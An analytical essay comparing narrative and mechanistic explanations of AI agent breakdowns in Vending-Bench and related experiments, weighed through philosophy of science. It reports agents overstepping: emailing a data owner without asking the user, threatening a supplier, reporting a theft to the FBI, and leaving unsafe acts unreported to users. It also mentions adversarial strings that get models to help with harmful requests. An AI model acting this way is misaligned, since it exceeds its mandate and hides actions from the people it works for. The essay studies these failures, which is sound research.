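Suppose a committed version of the account gives escalation a probability of 70% and each of the other three endings 10%, while the flexible version gives each of the four endings 25%. The Bayes factor, the probability one version gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it, shows how far the result should shift our opinion. If the agent escalates, the factor is 70 ÷ 25, or 2.8 to 1 in favour of the committed version. If it does anything else, the factor is 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5 to 1 in favour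 of the flexible one. Someone who began by thinking the two versions equally likely would give the committed version a 74% chance after an escalation and 29% after any other ending.

The committed theory can therefore gain more, but it can also lose. For example, Sonnet and Haiku escalated, while o3-mini repeated itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered. If we treat the five runs as independent, the combined factor is 2.8 × 2.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.5, which favours the flexible theory by 2 to 1. This is not a real result, because the percentages are invented and the five runs are not a random sample. Over many randomly sampled runs, the committed theory would come out ahead if more than about 47% escalated.

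A win for the flexible theory wouldn't support it much either. A person with no theory might also give four possible endings 25% each, so the flexible theory can only win when a bolder one fails. Popper would have said that it is not yet a scientific theory. The calculation doesn't disqualify it, but does count its vagueness as a disadvantage.

However, predicting escalation isn't enough to support a narrative explanation over a mechanistic one. Suppose the narrative explanation makes escalation 70% likely, and a mere habit of strengthening demands does too. The Bayes factor between the two explanations is then exactly 1, and no number of escalating transcripts will favor either. Most of the dramatic behavior in published transcripts may be evidence of this kind.

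### Blaming the simulation when a prediction fails

A theory that commits to a prediction can still escape refutation if its defenders blame a failure on something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, including those about the instruments. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can keep any belief, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs. Needing auxiliary assumptions is therefore no objection to the story account, but we have to look at which ones its defenders add, and when.

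The persona selection model provides the best-documented cases. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their model, and they discuss three kinds of behaviour that appear to fit that description.

Models make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". They also contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", then apologized and said it was true. Researchers have also used optimization to find near-gibberish strings that get some models to comply with harmful requests. It is hard to imagine a character who would become more willing to help with a crime because the request contained garbled text.

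Marks and colleagues think that in all three cases the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. The miscounting probably comes from the model's own limits. The contradiction may come from two conflicting ideas about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit something like a bug in the model, and they compare using one to changing a character's behavior by getting the author drunk.

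Marks and colleagues say what would count against the persona selection model, although it sounds as though it could explain any failure as a poor portrayal of a character. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, when it actually boils at 100°C. The author might have known the right figure and wanted the character to be wrong. Or the author might have been unable to write the character any better, perhaps because they also believed the figure was 50°C. The third possibility is that the line is not an attempt to portray the character at all. For example, the author could be using the digits in the book to send coded messages. Only this third possibility would count against the persona selection model.

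The persona selection model does rule something out, but very little of what goes wrong in practice, because an ordinary mistake will almost always have one of the first two explanations. Marks and colleagues also allow the model to stop playing the Assistant altogether. When people ask some assistants to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can eventually degenerate into text that resembles the training data, which Marks and colleagues describe as the persona breaking down. If a model can play the Assistant well, play it badly or not play it, hardly any single output is incompatible with the theory. The theory does exclude a model that systematically uses the Assistant as a front for its own goals, which matters a great deal for AI safety but doesn't help much with a case like the vending machine.

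The boiling-water test poses a bigger problem for the story account than for the persona selection model. The vending agents' false belief about their deliveries is like the false belief about water. If the language model understood the delivery emails and wrote a shopkeeper who did not, the mistake could be part of a plot. If the language model itself misunderstood the emails, no plot is needed to explain the mistake. The persona selection model is compatible with both possibilities, but the claim that a story starts the breakdown holds only if the mistake is part of the plot.

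Backlund and Petersson's findings make a simple misunderstanding more likely. The confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and the agents assumed the goods were there as soon as that day began, although they could arrive later in the day. Models from several companies made this mistake. A confusing email explains that more simply than several models independently starting a dramatic story in the same way.

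### Telling an honest refinement from an excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way of judging such defences in the 1970s. He thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of claims that they protect by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that other people have already discovered.

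The search for Neptune was a success for Newton's programme in this sense. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had calculated Neptune's position, later tried the same approach on an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity without it. Vulcan was still a respectable assumption, because astronomers knew where to look for it and could find out that it was wrong.

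Some supporters of the simulator account have set similar standards for themselves. In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) contrast legitimate refinements of a theory with "epicycles", the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. A legitimate refinement makes new, testable predictions, widens the theory's scope, and explains why the original version worked as far as it did. An epicycle makes the theory more complicated and only rationalizes evidence after the fact. They also think that a refinement should feel natural, but this is a poor guide when the theory is about stories, because a story fitted well to a transcript always feels natural.

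Marks and colleagues' explanation of the gibberish strings meets these criteria fairly well. Researchers had found the strings by searching for text that makes a reply begin compliantly, and models tend to continue a reply in the way it began. This suggests that a string should lose much of its effect if someone forces the reply to begin with a refusal, which is easy to check. Their explanation of the arithmetic contradiction, which they call their best guess, is weaker. A bias towards answering "No" is measurable, but the idea that the model holds conflicting beliefs about the Assistant doesn't obviously predict anything more.

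Describing o3-mini's run as an absurdist play fails almost completely as an explanation. Nobody proposed it before the result, and it can't be used to predict what o3-mini would do next time. It also doesn't explain why Sonnet, which had a similar false belief, ended up in a different kind of play.

WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that their general theory still needs much more work. They distinguish big predictions, which matter but are hard to check, from small ones that are easy to test but matter little in themselves. One of their big predictions is that AI built on language models is less likely to pursue alien goals single-mindedly than many people fear. For small predictions, they say only that "further research is needed". By Lakatos's standard, the programme is too young to call progressive or degenerating.

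### Whether "simulating" explains anything

Some critics in the forum discussions that followed *Simulators* made the more basic complaint that saying a model wrote a sentence because it was simulating a person who would write it does not seem to explain how the model works. A base model is a text predictor, so we already knew that it would write what such a person might have written. One critic compared this to predicting the moves of AlphaZero, a program trained to win board games, by working out which moves are most likely to win. That only describes what the program was trained to do.

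The objection is old. In a play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. "The agent panicked because the model was simulating a panicky shopkeeper" may be the same kind of explanation, because our only evidence of the shopkeeper's character is the panic it is supposed to explain.

But a theory that has made wrong predictions can't be empty, and people have derived wrong predictions from the simulator account. Some readers of *Simulators* concluded that language models could never outperform humans because the models only simulate human thought. Models have since outperformed humans at many tasks. Defenders reply that the essay never implied such a limit.

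Another example comes from *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a post whose author asked ChatGPT to review non-existent films in the voice of characters known for their honesty. Faithfully simulated, these characters should have admitted that they had never heard of the films, but they reviewed them anyway. The post argues that we get a better prediction by asking what text usually follows a question about a film on the internet.

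A defender could say that the model didn't know the films were invented and so could not write the characters any better. This is the same excuse as before, but here someone could test it by asking the model directly whether the films are real.

These failures depend on taking the word "simulation" fairly literally. Defenders usually prefer a weaker reading, in which the text itself develops over time and the model has learned the rules it follows. Nothing inside the model has to resemble a shopkeeper. This reading is much easier to defend, but also much closer to a description of the training task.

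Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, found a similar trade-off in claims about larger AI models. The weak claim is that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power to train it. They consider this easy to falsify but uninteresting by itself. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the errors fall. This is the claim people care about, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think it is unfalsifiable as it stands, because nobody specifies which abilities will appear or when. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis or of narrative escalation can attract interest with a strong claim and retreat to a weak one when criticized.

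Even the weak reading of the simulator account could be wrong. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* shows this with a thought experiment in which a good language model is given a special marker that never occurs in ordinary text. The altered model gives the marker a 1% probability at every step, and once the marker has appeared, the model produces nothing else. This hardly matters when the model is predicting text that people wrote, because the marker never comes up and the model loses only 1% of the probability it would have given to the correct word. But when the model generates its own text, its chance of avoiding the marker for 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A model can therefore be very good at predicting human text and still almost always produce something that no human would write.

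The post suggests that real models behave a little like this, because they often get caught in repetitive loops when they generate long texts, but it presents this explanation as uncertain. If it is right, the assumption that a model continues a text as some plausible writer would is least reliable in long transcripts that the model mostly wrote itself. Agents that run for months of simulated time produce such transcripts. o3-mini's 1,300 messages might then be the result of a failed simulation, with no genre involved.

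The objection therefore applies more to how people invoke the theory than to the theory itself. Saying that an agent panicked because it was simulating someone who panics explains nothing unless we can tell whom it was simulating without relying on the panic itself. Marks and colleagues at least try to do this, by looking for representations of characters inside the model and by studying how training on one behaviour changes others. Whether their theory predicted results such as emergent misalignment in advance is a disputed question of evidence.

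### Which versions of the story account can fail

The objections are strongest against the modest claim that a story shapes only the wording of a breakdown. Almost any wording resembles something in a vast collection of human text, so someone can almost always find a genre that fits. If the wording is also our only evidence for the story, using the story to explain the wording is circular. Transcripts alone therefore give us little reason to believe the claim, though it may well be true.

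The claim that a story starts the breakdown depends most on convenient assumptions. Its defenders can count the agent's first mistake as part of the story, which turns the best evidence for a mechanistic account into evidence for theirs. To avoid this, they would have to identify something dramatic in the transcript before the mistake, but Sonnet's published excerpts begin after it.

The claim that dramatic messages prevent an agent from recovering is easier to falsify. It predicts that calmer agents recover more often, which could turn out to be wrong. Popper's complaint about Adler therefore does not apply, as long as researchers decide what counts as dramatic before they know how each run ends.

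Gemini 2.0 Flash's messages were plainly dramatic, yet it recovered. This run counts against the idea that drama prevents recovery, although one run can't refute a claim about what usually happens. If supporters of the idea gave in to the temptation to call the run a redemption story afterwards, their claim would again fit any ending.

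## The case for explaining breakdowns by errors, context and training

Mechanistic accounts attribute a breakdown to a removable cause, so researchers can test them by changing only the supposed cause. If an agent failed because it misread a date, agents should fail less often when the date is clear. If it failed because its input had grown too long, a shorter input should help. Researchers have run such tests for several causes, though mostly in tasks much simpler than running a business.

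### A false belief about the task

Backlund and Petersson trace most failures in Vending-Bench to agents that acted as if goods had already arrived on the morning of the delivery date given in the confirmation email. The sub-agent then found nothing to stock and reported errors, and the agent tried to solve a problem that did not exist. A person could have recovered by waiting for the email announcing the delivery or checking the storeroom again later.

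None of these steps requires the model to be writing a story. An agent that thinks the stocking system is broken has good reason to look for technical support. The account also fits Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery, because the agent went back to work once it had corrected its false belief. That recovery is harder to explain if drama prevents recovery.

If this account is right, breakdowns should become much rarer when the confirmation email gives the exact hour of arrival, or when goods always arrive before the agent's day begins. Backlund and Petersson did not try either change, but they did vary the money available to GPT-4o mini. Cutting the starting balance from $500 to $100 lowered its sales significantly. Raising it to $2,500 increased them slightly, but runs varied too much to be sure of the effect. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended within 100 simulated days. These results mostly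 show that a poorer business sells less. An agent that goes bankrupt while working sensibly also stops selling, so sales alone don't show whether it broke down.

Backlund and Petersson also made this diagnosis after the fact. They found the misreading by examining runs that had gone wrong, and did not report how often it happened in runs that went well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering goods throughout its best run, presumably getting the same kind of email each time. If it sometimes misread the date there too and carried on, the false belief can only partly explain its worst run.

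A more direct test comes from Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They let GPT-5.5 work on a task until it first changed some data, for example by sending an email, and froze the simulation there. They then either kept the change or undid it. Separately, they either kept the app's confirmation or replaced it with a message saying that the operation had failed. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over and tried to finish the job. Over 1,040 runs, the models completed the following shares of the tasks:

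| | App confirmed the change | App reported a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 28% | 45% |
| Change kept | 49% | 38% |

A model that read a confirmation of a change that no longer existed was in roughly the same position as the vending agents, which believed a delivery had happened when it had not. It did much worse than a model that got an accurate report of failure. The same confirmation helped when it was true, so its wording alone did not cause the harm. Pakhomov and colleagues chose this comparison after a small pilot, before collecting the data. However, the failure message also stated that no data had changed, so part of the difference may come from how much information each message contained.

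The models often seem to have detected the false confirmation, since they repeated the original request in 53% of the runs where the change was missing and 10% of the runs where it was present. Also, an agent that fails an AppWorld task within 30 steps has not necessarily broken down. The experiment supports a link between false belief and failure, but not between failure and a letter to the FBI. To explain that letter, the account must also cover why Sonnet never looked in the storeroom again.

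### The length of the input

Language models often use long inputs less well than short ones, perhaps because the relevant facts are harder to pick out. In Vending-Bench, an agent's input stopped growing at the limit of 30,000 tokens. If the growth caused the breakdowns, agents should have stopped selling before their inputs reached that limit.

The models did not consistently stop selling when their memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's memory became full with the average day it stopped making sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full by day 51, but the model kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

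That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. But even a high correlation would not show that a full memory stops sales, because each run had a limited number of messages. A model that wrote little per simulated day would fill its memory later and also have more days in which to sell.

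The gaps for individual models are more informative. Sonnet kept selling goods for 51 days after its input stopped growing, so further growth cannot explain why it eventually stopped selling. In a typical Haiku run, the program had not yet dropped any messages when the model failed, so the loss of an important early message cannot explain the failure. The models could accept inputs of at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received.

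Input length may still contribute. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more memory, although they ran each memory size only five times. However, a shorter memory also removes the agent's old mistakes from its input, so the mistakes alone could explain the result.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can fail on a long task even if it never gets any worse. Suppose that it completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the task. The number of steps after which its chance of a perfect record falls to 50% is:

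H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has about the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this calculation and shows that real models do worse than it implies, because their accuracy falls as the task goes on.

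Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose a dull task. The model got a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model had added properly to its own previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next one wrong. Nearly all the models managed the first step almost perfectly, but even for the best in this test, Qwen3 32B, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns.

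To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many of these were wrong. This kept the input at turn 100 the same length regardless of how many errors it contained, which separated the effect of errors from the effect of length. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, so making a model larger helped it cope with a long history. But the largest models still became less accurate as the share of errors rose, just as smaller models did.

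Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of errors with another error. They describe this as a drift towards a personality that makes errors, which sounds much like the simulator account. But the record in their task is a list of running totals, which has no plot or rising tension. If errors can lead to more errors in a task like this, the same pattern in a vending agent is no particular reason to think that the agent was following a story.

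Failed tool calls can have a similar effect, at least in very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Given four possible calls, the models put a probability of 6% on a particular wrong one before trying it, and 54% after seeing it fail. Gumaan divided the change in the logarithm of the call's probability into two parts:

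total change = effect of having the call in the input + effect of learning that it failed

Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to isolate the effect of having the call in the input. This effect made up 83% of the total, so the models were mostly copying text from their input. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase, while telling the models not to repeat the call did not help.

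o3-mini's 1,300 messages of near-identical announcements look like this sort of copying. If they were, someone could have freed the agent by rewriting its earlier announcements in different words. But o3-mini is far more capable than Gumaan's models, and it is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not suffer from self-conditioning at all, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may weaken its habit of continuing whatever text it sees. The program also removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. Either their result does not carry over from sums to running a business, or something other than self-conditioning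 kept o3-mini repeating itself.

Self-conditioning is also harder to recognise outside a controlled task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They counted, for instance, cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of its own earlier messages. They warn that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct requires judgement.

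In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues edited the history of an agent that had made a wrong entry while filling in a plan, such as a week of meals. They changed the history so that the agent appeared to have made the right entry, but left the wrong one in the plan itself. The share of the next few entries that the agent got right fell from 50% to 44%, though it should have risen if errors in a history are simply harmful. When they left the error in the history and added a note explaining it and giving the correct entry, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. An agent's past mistakes may make new ones more likely, but the agent can also use them to see what still needs fixing.

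### Instructions that fade

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. An agent's instructions usually come at the start of its input, and they may receive a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows.

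If drift comes from the instructions fading, repeating them should reduce it. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The same four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed. Repeating the full instructions at intervals reduced the drift by 35–38%, and a brief reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22–27%. Correcting the particular symptoms that had changed reduced it by 87%, but these corrections had an advantage because they targeted the same items that the raters scored. None of these methods eliminated the drift. Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply, so the experiment may understate how much of the drift came from fading.

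Fading explains some breakdowns better than others. Leins and colleagues also cite research in which models that lost track of a user's constraints went back to their default way of responding, which for a model trained as an assistant is polite and helpful. An agent whose instructions have faded might well chat about its next step without taking it, as o3-mini did, but fading does not obviously explain why an agent would start issuing notices on the authority of the laws of physics.

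### Agents that try too hard

Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that has learned to put completion above almost everything else may respond to an obstacle by trying one workaround after another, each less reasonable than the last. Jha and colleagues studied this by giving agents everyday tasks and introducing harmless faults, such as a missing file or a website that refused further requests. They use "accidental meltdown" to mean an unsafe or harmful act that follows such a fault, not an emotional collapse.

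In one run, the agent had to analyse a data file on a website that kept refusing its requests. It looked for copies in an internet archive, tried to get around the refusal through another site, and found the owner's email address in their CV. It then emailed the owner to request the file, without asking the user, and searched the owner's GitHub account. This is similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search for executives and support teams, and nothing in the run suggests a story.

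Of the 1,920 runs with a fault, 1,244 (65%) contained at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity. The agents failed to tell the user about roughly half of these acts. The runs covered eight models and four of the programs that turn a model into an agent. A language model labelled the transcripts, so the results depend on how reliable its labels were. In a blind check, agreement was 96.5% on the labels and 89.2% on severity. Alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.963 for the labels.

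Jha and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the faults. Faults made the runs two to three times as long, and among the runs with faults, those with unsafe acts were longer than those without. But they compared only the number of steps and gave no rate of unsafe acts for the fault-free runs, so we don't know how far below 65% that rate would have been. The link with length is also hard to interpret, because an agent that takes more steps has more chances to do something unsafe.

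The experiment provides more evidence about the faults than about training. Jha and colleagues suspect that developers have optimized agents to be helpful without teaching them when to stop, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. They varied how much GPT-5 reasoned and found unsafe acts at every level, with no overall reduction at higher levels. Reasoning eliminated self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, so self-conditioning and the unsafe acts probably have different causes.

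Over-eagerness can explain why an agent does too much, but not why one gives up. It fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, which kept pressing its supplier for a refund, and the early part of Sonnet's shortest run, but not Sonnet's later refusal to continue on the grounds that the business was dead. Training probably also teaches agents to admit defeat when a task is impossible. But if training explains both persistence and giving up, we cannot use it to predict which to expect.

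### Detecting a breakdown from tool calls

Researchers could avoid some of these arguments with a measure of breakdown that ignores what the agent writes. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, proposed one that uses only the names of the tools an agent calls. It calculates the entropy of the last five calls, a standard measure of how varied they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all five calls go to the same tool, to 2.32 bits, when each goes to a different tool. The detector reports a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

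Five calls to three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, while five calls to four different tools have an entropy of 1.92 bits, so exceeding the threshold means using at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists the files in a folder, reads one, looks something up online, edits the file and runs a test would exceed it, although this is a sensible way to fix a bug. An agent stuck on one tool would never exceed it, even though Khanal and colleagues include repetitive loops in their description of a meltdown. Their program also ended any run in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps, so it cut short some of the clearest breakdowns.

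In 23,392 runs with ten models, the detector flagged meltdowns most often in two of the best. On the longest tasks, it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but none for most of the weaker models. Khanal and colleagues think that capable models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation for the flags is that capable models use a wider variety of tools. Deciding between these explanations would require reading a sample of the transcripts to check whether the flagged agents had really broken down, which Khanal and colleagues left for later. Their table of the detector's accuracy is blank. They describe a plan to set the detector's threshold using 50 human-labelled runs, but they set it using 1,590 short runs without such labels.

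### When a mechanistic account fits everything

Some mechanistic explanations are as flexible as narrative ones. "Context rot" is a popular name for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Every agent that breaks down late in a run has a long input, so anyone can blame context rot afterwards. If another agent does well with an equally long input, they can say the rot had not yet set in. "Distribution shift" means a model's inputs differ from its training data. Hardly any training text can have resembled a long correspondence about a simulated vending machine, so the phrase applies to successful runs as well as failed ones.

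These explanations become falsifiable when someone fixes a threshold in advance. For example, someone who blames context rot could predict that an agent with a memory of 60,000 tokens will stop selling at least 20 days earlier than the same agent with 10,000. Backlund and Petersson said what they would expect to see if growing inputs were to blame, but not how high a correlation would have changed their minds. The correlation is 0.167 or 0.81 depending on whether we include one model, so someone free to choose afterwards could use the same table to argue for either conclusion.

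Distribution shift can also have a precise meaning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The shift here was the difference between the artificial errors and the models' own. The models were significantly worse at correcting their own errors, even when the artificial ones covered the same kinds of mistake well. If they had corrected both equally well, this explanation would have been wrong. Sinha and colleagues also used artificial errors, so the result is a reason for caution about their running totals.

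In a follow-up experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues tested whether a false report of success changes where an agent directs its effort. They decided beforehand that only an effect of more than 3 percentage points would count. Their estimate was 4.6 points, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 2.989, so they kept to the threshold and recorded the question as unresolved.

Having several mechanistic causes to choose from makes the problem worse. Suppose there are five (a false belief, a long input, earlier errors, faded instructions and over-eagerness), and someone who knows how a failed run ended could plausibly blame each one in 60% of cases, whether or not it was responsible. If the five are independent, the chance that none seems to fit is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The claim that some mechanistic cause lies behind every breakdown would then look right about 99% of the time, even if it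 were false. Committing to one cause at a time is safer, for instance by predicting that an agent with a false belief about a delivery will start selling again within 20 messages of learning the truth.

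## What the story account must commit to before it can be tested

A prediction that an agent will start selling again within 20 messages of learning the truth can be proved wrong, because it specifies a cause, a result and a deadline. Defenders of the story account could be just as specific, but they would have to state how to recognise a genre, when it appears, whether the wording of past messages matters, whether different genres lead to different endings, whether a base model escalates in the same way, and how often each ending occurs.

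### Recognising a genre before the ending

Someone who calls a finished transcript a tragedy already knows how it ended. Researchers could avoid this by defining the genres and their signs in advance, then having raters apply the definitions after seeing only the beginning of each run. The signs of a collapse drama might include a deadline shorter than the last, an appeal to a higher authority than the last, a declaration that something is final, and third-person narration. Raters could then classify each run using a rule such as "at least three of these within 20 messages". Work logs, commercial disputes and farces would need their own rules.

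Every transcript should stop at the same point, for example 50 messages after the first failed attempt to stock the machine, because a cut just before the crisis would reveal the outcome. Smaller clues, such as message numbers, could also reveal it. Backlund and Petersson number the messages in their excerpts in the form 190/1076, so a rater who knows that a full run has 2,000 messages can see that that run ended early.

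The commitment fails if the raters can't agree, or if the runs they label as collapse dramas break down no more often than the others. People can agree on an easier question. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), three of the coauthors compared 90 pairs of texts written by a small language model, without labels and in shuffled order, and either picked the more story-like text in each pair or declared a tie. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.81 when disagreements involving a tie counted as minor, and 0.64 when all disagreements counted equally. Raters who had to tell a tragedy from a farce would probably agree less.

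Liu and colleagues also scored texts from 1 to 5 for their characters, their sequence of events and the world they describe. These scores measure how story-like a text is, but not how dramatic it is. A text about a cyclist who gets a flat tyre and rides home very happy scored 5, 5 and 4. The story account therefore needs a separate measure of escalation.

### Whether the drama comes first

If a story causes the breakdown, signs of the genre should appear before the agent's competence drops. Researchers would have to measure competence without considering tone, or an angry email could count as both the drama and the failure. In Vending-Bench, they could date the drop to the start of the first 50 consecutive messages in which the agent left the machine empty despite having goods in the storeroom. The prediction fails if the drop usually comes before the raters see any sign of the genre. If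 either order were equally likely, signs of the genre would come first in 15 or more of 20 runs only about 2% of the time.

If a story starts the breakdown, the drama must appear before the agent's first serious mistake. If drama prevents recovery, it must appear before the lasting loss of useful work, but the mistake can come first. A mistake might even bring on the drama. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how GPT-3 would sometimes make a slip, such as giving a character in a Victorian story a mobile phone. It would then continue as though a person had put the phone there on purpose, and the story would turn into science fiction or a dream. An agent's failed attempt to stock missing goods might change the genre of a work log in the same way. But a defender who can add this idea afterwards can claim support from either order of events, so they would have to choose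 a version before the test.

Researchers might be able to tell when the genre began without reading the text. Liu and colleagues searched three fairly small models for features (patterns of internal activity extracted by a separate program) that become more active as a text becomes more story-like. They found 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching these off lowered the scores for characters in the model's writing by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 for the same number of random features. If such features became active in an agent before its first mistake, that would be evidence for a story that no commentator could have read into the transcript afterwards.

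Some of the features seem to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, so a series of short, furious sentences might activate them even if they told no story. The features also did poorly at ranking fables by how story-like the fables were, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.21. They may be better at distinguishing stories from explanations than dramatic stories from dull ones.

### Changing the wording and changing the genre

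According to the wording commitment, an agent with calmer past messages would do better even if the facts were the same. To test this, researchers would rewrite those messages in flat prose, keep every fact, decision and error, and let the agent continue. A flat version of Claude 3.5 Haiku's best-known email would ask the supplier for $30,926.50 within one second and leave out the threat of legal annihilation. The deadline is hard to classify because it is both part of the agent's demand and the most dramatic thing in the email. Researchers could keep or soften such details, as long as they decide before running the agents.

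The story account's claim about wording fails if agents with flatly worded histories break down about as often as agents with dramatically worded ones. A defender might reply that the drama was in the events, since reporting a theft to the FBI is a plot development however dully the agent words it. That defender gives up the claim about wording, but the new claim can also be tested. Researchers could replace the report to the FBI with an equally mistaken but boring act, such as asking the bank to reverse the charge, and check whether more agents recover.

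Even if flattening helps, the story may not be the reason. Models tend to copy their own tone, and furious messages may simply replace useful ones. The direction commitment, that different genres lead to different endings, helps separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents with the same problem a few lines of narration written as tragedy, farce or redemption. If the story account is right, tragedy should lead to more closures and redemption to more recoveries. If every style does the same damage, the plot is probably not the cause. The narration must also contain no useful information. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after its narrated character noticed the date on an email, and a hint like that would help an agent in any genre.

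*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) shows how to change the story around a task while keeping the task the same. The researchers built three text games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. Each had the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. In 1,890 sessions with three models, the agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the theft game. These preferences did not weaken in a small follow-up that replaced the names of the actions with meaningless codes. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the disease game were less likely to succeed.

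They then registered a prediction that agents in a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would talk more than the average for the first three. Talking made up 21.3% of actions in the kitchen, compared with an average of 17.7%, so the prediction succeeded. But it was not very risky, because the computer game's 6.2% had pulled the average down. The other two games averaged about 23.5%, higher than the kitchen's figure.

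The games also cleared the agent's memory between stages, so nothing could build up over a long run. An agent that runs tests in a detective game may be following professional habits rather than a plot. A defender of the story account would have to make a similar prediction about endings, for example that tragic narration will raise the share of businesses that close by at least 20 percentage points.

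### Whether a base model escalates too

According to the story account, the drama comes from a model's pretraining text. If that is right, a base model should also escalate when it continues an agent's transcript. Researchers could have a base model and its post-trained version each write the next message many times, then have blind raters judge all the messages. One message at a time is enough, so the base model doesn't have to run a business with tools, which it hasn't learned to do. The commitment fails if only the post-trained model escalates, because post-training would then be the more likely source of the drama.

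Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect a post-trained model to inherit some of its behaviour from its base model. They cite evidence that the base model's features mostly carry over, and a study in which fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. But in their coin-toss experiment, only the post-trained model favoured the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, so predicting identical behaviour is probably too strong. A defender of the story account could instead predict that the base model will escalate at least half as often as the post-trained model. If that prediction came true, it would be weak evidence for the account, because a base model that merely copied the tone of the earlier messages would also escalate.

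### How often each ending occurs

Under the original simulator account, a perfectly trained model would continue a text with the same probabilities as its training text. If a model has begun to treat a work log as a story about a struggling shop, its runs should therefore end in ruin or recovery about as often as such stories do in the training text. This prediction would fail if the two sets of rates differed by more than a margin researchers chose beforehand.

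Choosing the stories is the hard part, because different genres tend to end differently. Tragedies end badly by definition, while business memoirs mostly come from people whose businesses survived. Most developers also do not publish their training text. A practical substitute would be to have the base model write several hundred stories from the same opening and count how often each kind of ending occurs.

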